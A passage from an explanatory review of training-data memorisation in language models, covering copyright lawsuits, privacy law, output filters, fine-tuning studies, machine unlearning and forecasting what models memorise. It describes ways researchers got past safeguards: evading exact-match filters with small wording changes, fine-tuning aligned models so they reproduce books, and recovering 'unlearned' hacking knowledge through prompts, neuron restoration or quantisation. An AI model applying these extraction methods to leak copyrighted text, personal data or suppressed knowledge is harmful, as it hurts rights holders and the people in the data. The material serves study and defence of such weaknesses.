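Both sides also tried to make the models copy. OpenAI's expert chose 710 of the news publishers' works at random, asked the models about them, and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. Using prompts designed to extract text from 19 works, the expert recovered an average of 2.3% of their content.

The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, as well as models and settings that ChatGPT users can't access. OpenAI reports that they extracted parts of less than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. It cites these figures as evidence that copying is rare even under extreme conditions. But the *Times*'s claims alone cover 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000. This number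 only illustrates the scale, because OpenAI's percentage is an upper limit for several publishers' works combined, and the share for the *Times* alone could be higher or lower.

In the authors' case, an expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all containing passages from the books. The longest continuous passage the models produced was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, a novel from which Ahmed and colleagues had recovered nothing with GPT-4.1. The results don't conflict, because the lawsuit concerns older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. But failing to extract a text with one procedure and one model is weak evidence about what other procedures and models would produce.

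### The dispute over the sample

The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million conversations as evidence. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and replaced about a tenth of those the publishers had selected for the sample. The first version OpenAI handed over contained 19 billion redactions, and the judge called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses.

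Heavy redaction could lower the count, because blacking out a word mid-passage breaks an exact match. The effect of the deletions is harder to judge. If the missing conversations were like the rest, replacing a tenth of the sample would hardly change the rate. But they may have been different, since users had chosen to delete some of them, and OpenAI has said that it cannot restore them. The publishers also argue that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, though this matters more for measuring copying from the web than copying from memory.

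Random error is a smaller problem. If the sample were truly random, 24 instances would imply an expected number of probably about 15 to 36 per 20 million conversations. The sanctions motion gives only one side's account, and the rates are OpenAI's. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main motions.

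### The Munich judgment

In GEMA's case against OpenAI, a Munich court relied on ChatGPT's answers to plain requests for well-known German song lyrics. The court compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. In November 2025, it held that both the outputs and the memorised lyrics inside the model were infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

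The court had to decide only whether ChatGPT's model contained these particular songs, so it did not need to know how often ChatGPT recites lyrics. Popular lyrics are among the texts a model is most likely to memorise because they appear on many websites. The case therefore does not show how much the model has memorised of less popular work.

As Ahmed and colleagues explain, two US judges ruled in 2025 that training on books can be fair use, a legal exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not provided convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

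### The European test for personal data

If a model trained on personal data is anonymous, European data protection law does not apply to the model itself. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set two conditions for anonymity. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

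This test covers both what a model can disclose and what it tends to disclose. A low rate of disclosure in everyday conversations is relevant to accidental leaks, but it does not rule out deliberate extraction. In 2023, ChatGPT would have looked safe under the first standard extraction method that Nasr and colleagues tried, but they then recovered contact details with a simple request and $200. The Board set no numerical threshold or query budget, so regulators have to judge which extraction attempts are realistic.

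### Personal data and live credentials

To show that a chatbot has disclosed someone's details from memory, an investigator has to find the same details in text that could have been in the training data, and rule out the prompt and web search as sources. The email signature and phone numbers from ChatGPT meet this standard. The check matters because models also invent plausible details. Nasr and colleagues confirmed personal information in 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain it. The details in the rest may have been invented, or real but missing from the nine terabytes searched.

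Public datasets contain many secrets that a model could learn. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search by the security company Truffle Security of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The company found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, such as passwords and access keys, across 6,003 datasets. These included 8,594 database logins, though many of those seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects.

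One working key for Amazon's cloud service belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of a public research collection, which others copied about 18 times. Such copying can make a model more likely to memorise a secret that no one meant to publish.

The scan did not test any language model, so it does not show that one has disclosed these credentials. Developers may never have trained on many of the datasets, or may have filtered the keys out first. Eighteen copies would also have less effect in trillions of tokens than in the much smaller datasets of the Hubble experiments. But ChatGPT produced an exact bitcoin address, so random strings can be extracted from commercial models in at least some cases. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but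 it did check that the credentials worked.

### What closed systems cannot show

With an open model, researchers can calculate how likely the model is to generate a passage and compare that with the probability for unseen text. A commercial chatbot usually returns only the text it generates. Ahmed and colleagues could not use beam search, which had helped to reproduce *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, and were limited to the settings each company offered. When a passage did not appear, they could not tell whether its probability was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

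A failed attempt also has more possible causes. The model may not have memorised the text, it may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the answer. Gemini occasionally returned an empty response with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material, evidently because a filter had blocked the answer. A polite refusal or a loose paraphrase is much harder to interpret.

Companies can change a system at any time, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Outsiders also don't know what was in the training data. This matters little when a model reproduces pages of a novel, but when it reproduces none, outsiders can't tell whether the developer trained it on the book.

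OpenAI could answer many of these questions because it has the training data, the conversation logs and the models without the output filter. It also ran tests to find the training passages its models were most likely to reproduce, and used the results to build that filter. The publishers' experts have seen some of this material, but only under court orders and tight restrictions. Other researchers have to work with the finished product, although some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which can make a model output memorised text that the standard version does not.

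## Suppressed or deleted text that comes back

A developer who learns that a model reproduces someone's text can filter the outputs, train the model to decline requests for it, or try to remove the text from the weights. Retraining without the text would be more reliable, but it is too expensive to repeat after every complaint. The cheaper methods often work on the prompts that developers test, but the text may still be in the weights. Several studies have recovered such text by changing the request or by training the model further.

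### Output filters

An output filter compares what a model writes with protected text and blocks matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes an especially strict one. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether the token would complete a sequence of a fixed length that occurs anywhere in the training data. If so, the filter picks a different token, so the model can't reproduce any training sequence of that length word for word.

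The model still disclosed training text, with small changes. When a token was blocked, the model could use a slightly different word and then return to the memorised passage. Requests for a different style of writing also produced text that a person would recognise as a copy, though it no longer matched the training data exactly. The team got past a similar filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in much the same way.

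Exact-match filters miss near-duplicates, as exact deduplication does. A looser filter would catch them, but it would also block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases. Because the filter is separate software, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

### Later training that exposes earlier text

Memorised text can also become easier to extract after further training, even if the new data doesn't contain it. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found this with personal details in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025). Some details that they could not extract at first became extractable once the model had trained on other, similar-looking details. These made up as much as a third of the memorised details in their experiments. Removing some people's details from the training data could also lead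 the model to memorise other people's.

The model had presumably stored the late-appearing details from the start, but too weakly for the test to detect. A developer who tests a model after one stage of training can therefore miss details that the next stage will expose.

Training a model to be an assistant usually makes it reproduce less memorised text, as the ParaPO results for book passages showed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can reverse this. They measured how much of a book appeared in a model's outputs, counting only runs of at least five words. The share reached 92.0% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, but was between 10.5% and 24.5% for the aligned version, depending on the book. Further fine-tuning of the aligned version raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

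The fine-tuning data did not include the test books, so the model could not have learned their wording from fine-tuning. The five-word minimum is controversial, but the base model's longest match was 2,680 words, which neither chance nor a plot summary could explain.

### Books from fine-tuned commercial models

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, a task a company might want a writing assistant to do. They then gave each model detailed summaries of passages from a book that was not in the fine-tuning data, and generated 100 outputs per passage. For 30 of the test books, the fine-tuning data came from the same author's other works. For the remaining 51, by 32 other authors, it came only from Haruki Murakami's novels.

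The fine-tuned models reproduced long passages from these books, the longest of which was more than 460 consecutive words. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o reproduced 425 words of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* in a single output. Without fine-tuning, its longest match with that book was 18 words.

Earlier evidence of the effect comes from an experiment Cooper describes, in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted passages of more than 50 tokens from *New York Times* articles.

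To find out which kinds of fine-tuning data have this effect, Liu and colleagues also tried books by random pairs of authors and books in the public domain. Both led to about as much extraction as the main experiments. A customer could therefore produce the effect without fine-tuning on any copyrighted text. Fine-tuning on stories written by a language model had a much smaller effect. The table shows the results for *The Handmaid's Tale*, where coverage is the share of the book's words that appeared in runs of at least five.

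| Model | Fine-tuning data | Coverage | Longest match in one output, in words | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 6.3% | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Murakami | 72.3% | 425 | 551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Murakami | 70.8% | 326 | 589 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 | 11 |
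| DeepSeek V3.1 | Murakami | 50.6% | 244 | 142 |

All the models learned the same task, so the task alone does not explain the long matches. Training on real books was much more effective than training on synthetic stories at bringing out the text, though the experiment doesn't show why. But Gemini and DeepSeek produced some long matches even after training on synthetic stories, so real literature is not necessary.

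The models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one summarised. This happened in 39.9% of matches longer than 20 words for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. The reproduced text usually came from passages similar in meaning to the one summarised. These cases are good evidence of memorisation, because a summary of one scene is unlikely to supply the wording of another. Someone who asks for a new scene in an author's style could also unknowingly receive an existing one.

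Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers trained on complete copies of the books, because 80 of the 81 are in Books3 or in Library Genesis, another pirated collection. They searched for the longest matches in two web datasets of about 4 trillion tokens each. About 13% of the matches over 150 words were in neither dataset, even ignoring differences in case and punctuation. This suggests training on full copies, but the other 87% were on the web in some form, and other web data may contain some of the missing 13%. The models tended to reproduce more of the books that had more ratings on the review site Goodreads, which is consistent with popular books appearing repeatedly in the training data.

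Google's filter still worked on the fine-tuned Gemini. It often returned an empty response with a code that identified the book, so the figures for Gemini may be too low. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books to check output against, although a filter could instead use compact fingerprints of short sequences.

### The dispute over coverage

The study's best-known result is that the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper argued in September 2026 that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. Cooper accepts that the longest matches are real extraction and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text, and considers it very plausible that commercial models hold large amounts of copyrighted text that nobody has yet found. The dispute is over how much of each book the experiments recovered.

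The first objection is that five words are too few, far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens (about 37 words). Coincidental matches were also more likely because each model wrote 100 outputs per passage, about 100 times the length of the book in total, and the study compared every output with the whole book. If one output included a common phrase that occurs six times in the book, all six occurrences counted as covered.

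The second is that the prompts may have supplied some of the wording. Each summary was about half as long as its passage, followed the same order and kept the characters' names. The researchers excluded any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can rearrange words from a summary into a new run that matches the book. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip to a marsh. A model that combined these details into the obvious sentence would match eight words of the original. For GPT-4o, the researchers' code also included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

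A matched comparison with books published after the models' training would test both objections, but the study didn't include one. Cooper does not accept the synthetic stories as a substitute, because that comparison changes the fine-tuning data and still tests the same books. Fine-tuning on real novels might also make a model better at turning a summary into the kind of prose found in novels. An earlier version of the paper called the synthetic-story result "near-zero extraction", although GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%. Cooper argues that if 19.4% is near zero, the same figure in the main experiments can't be evidence that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

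### What the revised paper adds

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds a table of match lengths and two controls for coincidental matches. It does not cite Cooper's critique or reply to it directly. The first control compares one book with an unrelated book, and average coverage was 0.9%. The second compares a book with everything the fine-tuned models wrote from summaries of an unrelated book, and average coverage was 11.1%. In the main experiments, average coverage was 35.2% for books by the same author as the fine-tuning data and 48.5% for books by other authors.

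Coincidence alone therefore does not explain the results. But the second control does not test the problem with the prompts, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain the tested book's names and events. It also partly supports Cooper's point about style. Given summaries of the right book, GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored below 11.1% on 28 of the 30 books in this control. Fine-tuned models matched a typical book more often than that, even while writing about something else. Fine-tuning must therefore make short matches more common for reasons other than memory of that book, which exaggerates the increases in coverage that the paper reports.

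Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that shared more wording with their passages led to more extraction. On average, a summary contained 57% of the names in its passage and 20% of the other significant words. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, this overlap had almost no correlation with the longest match the model produced. This is further evidence that the long matches come from memory. It provides little evidence about the short ones, because the check used only the longest match for each passage.

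Agreement between the models is similarly ambiguous. Coverage of individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher for every pair of models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries and wrote about the same events, so some agreement would be likely even without memorisation.

The results for single books show how much the meaning of a coverage figure can vary. These are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami.

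| Book | Coverage | Longest match in one output, in words | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 69.2% | 444 | 1,256 |
| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 43.0% | 17 | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 25.4% | 15 | 0 |

GPT-4o clearly memorised large parts of *Coraline* and *A Game of Thrones*. For *The Client*, coverage was 47.2% but no match was longer than 20 words, so the coverage figure is weak evidence that the model had memorised any of the book. Cooper found 24 such cases among the 243 combinations of book and model, with coverage of 20% to 51%. The last two columns count only matches with the passage in the summary, so they may miss text from elsewhere in the book.

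Even for *A Game of Thrones*, the well-supported share is uncertain. If the 1,256 longer matches don't overlap, they contain at least 26,000 words, or about 9% of the novel. The true share is probably higher, since some matches are hundreds of words long, but these figures don't show that it is close to 69%.

### Cost and usefulness to a reader

Liu and colleagues suggest that users could extract substantial parts of a book with little effort, and that the output could replace the original. They did not report what their experiments cost, but Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. For that price, someone would get fragments of the book mixed with invented text, and would need a copy of the book to pick out the fragments and put them in order. The summaries in the prompts also came from the book.

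These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone would use the method to avoid buying a novel, but they matter less to someone who wants a single passage. At Cooper's estimated prices, fine-tuning costs about $300, and generating 100 outputs for one passage then costs less than 60 cents. A company whose writing assistant reproduces 400 words of a novel may also have a legal problem, even if nobody could assemble the rest of the book.

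### Unlearning under different questions

Machine unlearning is meant to remove memorised text from a model's weights, which filters and assistant training are not designed to do. It changes a trained model so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without full retraining. In December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* reported that researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

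The figure comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small aligned model, on a public dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom the model could not have known about beforehand. They then used four unlearning methods to remove what the model had learned about two of those authors, who were the subject of 40 questions in total.

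The standard test for this dataset, called Forget Quality, compares the model after unlearning with one that never trained on the removed authors. A score near 1 means the two respond similarly to the original questions. For the new test, a second language model wrote prompts of eight kinds, such as role play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and revised them when they failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

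| Unlearning method | Forget Quality | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model against the true answers, while RMU disrupts its internal representation of the unwanted material. The 84.3% figure is the average for RMU, which also did worst on the standard test. But even SimNPO, which had an almost perfect Forget Quality, had a recovery rate only 13 percentage points lower than the model without unlearning.

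Multiple-choice prompts recovered between 45% and 70% of the answers, depending on the method, while prompts that asked the model to complete a text recovered between 72.5% and 95%. The questions that revealed the most usually differed from one unlearning method to another, so a developer can't use one model's failures to predict which facts another will disclose.

### What the 84.3% leaves out

Gupta and colleagues don't report the same test for a model that was never trained on the two authors, so the table has an upper reference point but no lower one. Such a model would get some answers right by guessing. In the paper's main example, SimNPO's model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the surname. Another question asks for the same author's gender, which could also be guessed.

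This missing number could change the conclusion. If a model that never saw the authors scored zero, NPO would have removed about a sixth of what the test can recover. If it scored 60%, NPO would have removed more than half:

(87.5 − 72.8) / (87.5 − 60) = 0.53

The scoring is also unreliable. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the automatic decision on seven. In one error, the model invented two wrong occupations for an author's parents and scored 0.739, above the low passing threshold of 0.2. In another, a correct answer scored 0.190 and counted as a failure. Ten answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the software revised and retried failed prompts, and each retry was another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

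Some of the recoveries are certainly real. After unlearning with NPO, the model reproduced, word for word from the training data, a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. This shows that a good score on the standard test does not guarantee that the facts are gone, but the study's percentages are not reliable estimates of how much remains.

When the researchers translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of 1,116 answers counted as leaks. This rate is far lower, but the two rates are not comparable because the researchers measured this one by word overlap with the true answer. If they compared the answers with English text, a correct answer in Arabic would have scored close to zero.

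The experiment covers one small model and facts it had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. A real person's details might appear in many forms across many documents, which could make them harder to remove.

### Evidence from inside the models

Prompting a model can reveal that information remains after unlearning, but not how unlearning hid it. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of the internal workings of 23 models after unlearning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the results. The unlearning was meant to remove knowledge useful for hacking, so this study also concerns facts rather than exact wording.

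The usual test is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, with four options each. After unlearning, some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The researchers then left out the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

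The researchers found that unlearning had hidden the answers in two ways. In some models, any text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal calculations. For two of the methods, the researchers identified a consistent shift in the model's internal activity. Removing it raised the share of questions for which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In other models, including those that used NPO and SimNPO, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the calculation and was then suppressed near the output.

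In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and the models again ranked some of the suppressed answers first. That few neurons are unlikely to have held all the missing knowledge, so most of it probably remained elsewhere. However, a model can pick the right answer from four options without being able to produce it unprompted. In the other nine models, the correct answer did not rank first for most of the questions, so unlearning may have removed more from them.

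An outsider can't restore neurons in a commercial chatbot, but may be able to fine-tune it. In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others that could not be worked out from the first group. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the facts must still have been in the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* has the same basic design, in which fine-tuning on one author's books leads a model to reproduce text from another's.

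Suppressed information can return without anyone trying to recover it. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which quantisation revealed supposedly forgotten content. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer digits so that a model needs less memory, and many developers routinely use it before release. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, and rounding may erase those changes. A developer could therefore test the full version of a model, find that it no longer discloses a passage, and release a quantised version that does.

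## Forecasting what will be memorised and what will be disclosed

Unlearning often leaves text in the weights, so developers would like to know, while they can still change the training data, which passages a model will memorise. They may also want to forecast how much it will memorise in total and which prompts will make it output the text. Researchers can now forecast the total roughly, and the passages fairly well in some settings, but they have barely started to forecast the prompts.

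### Smaller models and earlier checkpoints

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a trial run that uses little compute can show which passages a model trained with much more compute will memorise. They ran the prefix test on the Pythia models, using greedy decoding and 32 tokens each for the prefix and suffix. They used the passages that a smaller model had memorised as the prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model.

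Precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model memorises. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the prediction includes.

| Model used for the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If the large model memorises 1,000 passages, the smallest model would correctly predict 197 of them, miss 803, and wrongly flag about 9 others. The misses matter most to a developer who wants to keep certain text out of a model. A false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, but after a miss the developer pays for the full training run and gets a model that can leak the text. With recall this low, a developer can't assume a passage is safe just because a small model didn't memorise it.

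Checkpoints of the large model were no better than smaller models at predicting memorisation for the same amount of compute. Recall was 50.0% after 16% of training and passed 90% only after 86% of training. (An earlier draft reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.) Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so fully training a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes about 12% as much compute as training the large one. The smaller model still had higher recall than the checkpoint at 16%, although the two figures may cover different parts of the data.

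Biderman and colleagues suggested putting sensitive text early in the training data, so that a short trial would include it. Their suggestion relied on evidence that a text's position did not affect memorisation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper on training dynamics, reports that better methods have since shown that models memorise later text more readily. A trial that tests text soon after the model saw it may therefore overestimate what the finished model will retain.

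### Forecasts for pre-training

The position paper, which shares its first author with the 2023 study, still treats predicting which individual sequences will be memorised as an open problem. Developers can already use small training runs to forecast a large model's average prediction error with reasonable accuracy, but an average over a whole dataset gives little information about any one passage. The paper suggests that a theory would have to combine the model's remaining capacity, how well it models language at each stage of training, and the other data that takes up the same capacity.

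Eichin and colleagues have since made some progress in predicting memorisation from early checkpoints. They trained a simple classifier on measurements from Pythia 1B after 10,000 updates, about 7% of training. One measurement was how closely an update from a passage matches the direction that would make the passage more probable, and another was how far updates from other data push the opposite way. Using these and the model's prediction error on the passage, the classifier identified memorised passages with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% from prediction error alone. For Pythia 6.9B, the accuracies were 88.3% and 77.3%.

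These results come from only 128 passages per model, half of them memorised. In real training data, memorised passages are far rarer, so false alarms would be much more common. The measurements also require too much computation for a complete dataset, and the researchers describe the classifier as a proof of concept.

### Predicting memorisation before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is an easier case because the dataset is smaller and the developer already has the base model. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) tried to predict, before fine-tuning a base model, which passages it would memorise. They used Pythia 1.4B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and six kinds of text: web pages, old books, mathematical web pages, code, the Enron emails, and users' conversations with ChatGPT. For most kinds of text, each fine-tuning run made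 one pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens.

After a run, they applied the prefix test with greedy decoding, this time with 50 tokens each for the prefix and the suffix. They excluded sequences that the base model could already complete. The results of one run became the labels for training a classifier, which then had to predict the labels for other sequences from six measurements of the base model and the text:

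- how much a standard compression program shrinks the text
- perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the base model
- how much that surprise varies from token to token
- the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly the passage would change the weights
- how far the model's loss on the passage falls after one small training step on that passage alone
- the same fall as a fraction of the starting loss.

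Loss here is the average of −log P(token) over the 50 tokens of the continuation. If θ stands for the weights and η for the size of the step, the fall in loss is

ΔL = L(θ) − L(θ − η∇L(θ))

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient. For one notice in an old book, the loss started at 0.147 and fell by 0.0109, or about 7%. For one piece of code, it started at 2.877 and fell by 0.0215, which is more in absolute terms but less than 1% of the starting loss. After measuring each passage, the researchers discarded the update, so the base model stayed the same.

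The classifier's score, called AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random memorised passage above a random unmemorised one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for Pythia when the classifier trained on four fifths of the sequences and predicted the rest.

| Text | Share memorised | AUC, compression only | AUC, all measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.997 |
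| Old books | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Mathematical pages | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.983 |
| Code | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.944 |
| Chats | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.900 |
| Emails | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.985 |

Qwen and Llama gave similar results for most kinds of text, but their scores for emails were lower, at 0.892 and 0.850. The researchers removed duplicates before calculating these scores, so the classifier was not just detecting repeated sequences.

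The near-perfect score for web pages comes from only about 70 memorised passages. The published examples include cookie notices, Bible verses and part of the US Declaration of Independence. Pythia had almost certainly seen much of this text before fine-tuning, and the exclusion rule removed only passages the base model could already complete exactly. A passage it completed with one wrong token could still count as newly memorised. The classifier may therefore be partly identifying text the model could already nearly complete, which is easier than predicting what it will memorise from private documents.

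### How many flagged passages are false alarms

A developer could rank a dataset by predicted risk and inspect only the top of the list. To test this, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned each model on another million sequences, this time including duplicates, and ranked them with the classifier from the first run. With Pythia, the top 1% contained 94.6% of the memorised web passages but only 7.2% of the memorised chat passages.

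High recall does not mean that most flagged passages are memorised. Precision also depends on how common memorisation is:

precision = recall × share memorised / share flagged

The paper doesn't state how many passages the models memorised in this second run, but its precision and recall figures imply the number. Of the 1,000 web passages in the top 0.1%, 5.7%, or 57, were memorised. These were 62.0% of all the memorised web passages, so the million passages contained about 92 memorised ones. For the top 1%, the formula gives a precision of 0.946 × 0.000092 / 0.01, or 0.9%. The next table shows the same calculation for each kind of text.

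| Text | Memorised passages in the million | Memorised passages in the top 10,000 | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 92 | 87 | 9,913 | 5 |
| Old books | 620 | 610 | 9,390 | 10 |
| Mathematical pages | 1,460 | 1,070 | 8,930 | 390 |
| Code | 14,000 | 4,600 | 5,400 | 9,400 |
| Chats | 39,000 | 2,820 | 7,180 | 36,000 |

For web pages, over 99% of the flagged passages are false alarms, even though the classifier ranks passages almost perfectly. This may be acceptable to a developer who deletes the flagged passages automatically, because they make up only 1% of the data, but perhaps not to someone who has to read all 10,000 to find the 87 that were flagged correctly.

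For chats, a list of 10,000 passages could include at most about 26% of the 39,000 memorised ones. The classifier's top 10,000 included 7.2%, about seven times the share expected by chance. Inspecting the top 10% of its ranking raised recall to 37.5%.

A developer could probably predict memorisation in chats better by counting copies. Many of the memorised chat passages had duplicates, which the six measurements don't count. In a separate test that kept duplicates, a classifier using only copy counts and compression scored 0.960 on chats, while one using perplexity and its variation scored 0.791.

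For some kinds of text, the classifier adds little to a ranking by perplexity, which needs no labelled run. Perplexity alone put 89.1% of the memorised web passages, 96.4% of the book passages and 7.3% of the chat passages in Pythia's top 1%. The classifier improved recall most on mathematical pages, from 39.1% to 73.5%.

### Four routes to memorisation

Borkar and colleagues also used the single training step to study why some passages are easier to predict than others. They put passages with a starting loss below 0.1 in one group, because the base model could nearly reproduce many of them. They compared every other passage with passages that had about the same starting loss. They classified it as fast if its loss fell more than the losses of 75% of those passages, slow if it fell less than the losses of 75% of them, and moderate otherwise. The table shows how the passages Pythia memorised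 divide between these groups.

| Group | Code | Web pages | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low starting loss | 18% | 23% | 6% |
| Fast | 44% | 39% | 28% |
| Moderate | 29% | 31% | 45% |
| Slow | 9% | 7% | 21% |

By definition, about a quarter of passages with a higher starting loss are fast, half are moderate and a quarter are slow. The memorised chats in this group divide in almost the same way (30%, 48% and 22%), so for chats, the fall in loss adds hardly any information beyond the starting loss. Memorised code in this group divides into 54%, 35% and 11%, so for code, a fast fall is a useful warning sign.

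Overlap with earlier training data helps explain these differences. For Pythia, the researchers added up how often each eight-token sequence in a passage's continuation occurred in the Pile. For code, the median total was 97,500 for passages with a low starting loss, 637 for fast ones, 223 for moderate ones and 114 for slow ones. The base model had evidently learned parts of many passages before fine-tuning began.

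Whether the model then memorised a passage was more closely related to repetition within the fine-tuning data. The researchers compared memorised passages with others whose loss started at a similar level and fell by a similar amount. For moderate chats, memorised passages had a median of 5,100 matching eight-token runs elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 105 for the others. Emails were an exception for Pythia, perhaps because so many share the same headers and disclaimers, but they followed the usual pattern when the researchers counted 32-token runs.

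These are correlations, but they agree with the experiments that planted near-duplicates. They also suggest that the results on chats were poor because the six measurements describe each passage separately and don't directly show how much of it the fine-tuning data repeats elsewhere.

### Other kinds of text and larger models

A developer would save work by training the classifier once and reusing it. With Pythia, a classifier trained on one kind of text had an AUC of at least 0.907 on every other kind except chats, where its AUC was between 0.765 and 0.849. A classifier trained on one model family and applied to another had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.964 when it was applied to the same family.

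Predictions also carried over between sizes of Qwen 2.5. A classifier trained on the 0.5-billion-parameter model's labels predicted what the 14-billion-parameter model would memorise with an AUC of 0.965 for web pages, 0.909 for code and 0.734 for chats. The larger model memorised 93% to 95% of the passages that the smaller one did, plus many others, which matches the high precision and low recall in the Pythia study. Unlike a direct comparison of the two models, the classifier can flag passages that the smaller model did not memorise.

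Larger models memorise more, so a list of fixed length covers a smaller share of what they have memorised. For code, recall in the top 1% fell from 29.5% for the smallest Qwen model to 8.8% for the largest, while precision rose from 52.7% to 71.0%. The largest model had memorised about 81,000 of the million passages, about eight times as many as the list could hold.

The same models provide a forecast of how much a model will memorise. Borkar and colleagues fitted the formula

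share memorised = c × Nᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and c and b are constants. The exponent b was 0.43 for code, 0.39 for chats and 0.83 for web pages. A model ten times as large would therefore memorise about 2.7 times as much code, since 10^0.43 is about 2.7, and 6.8 times as much web text.

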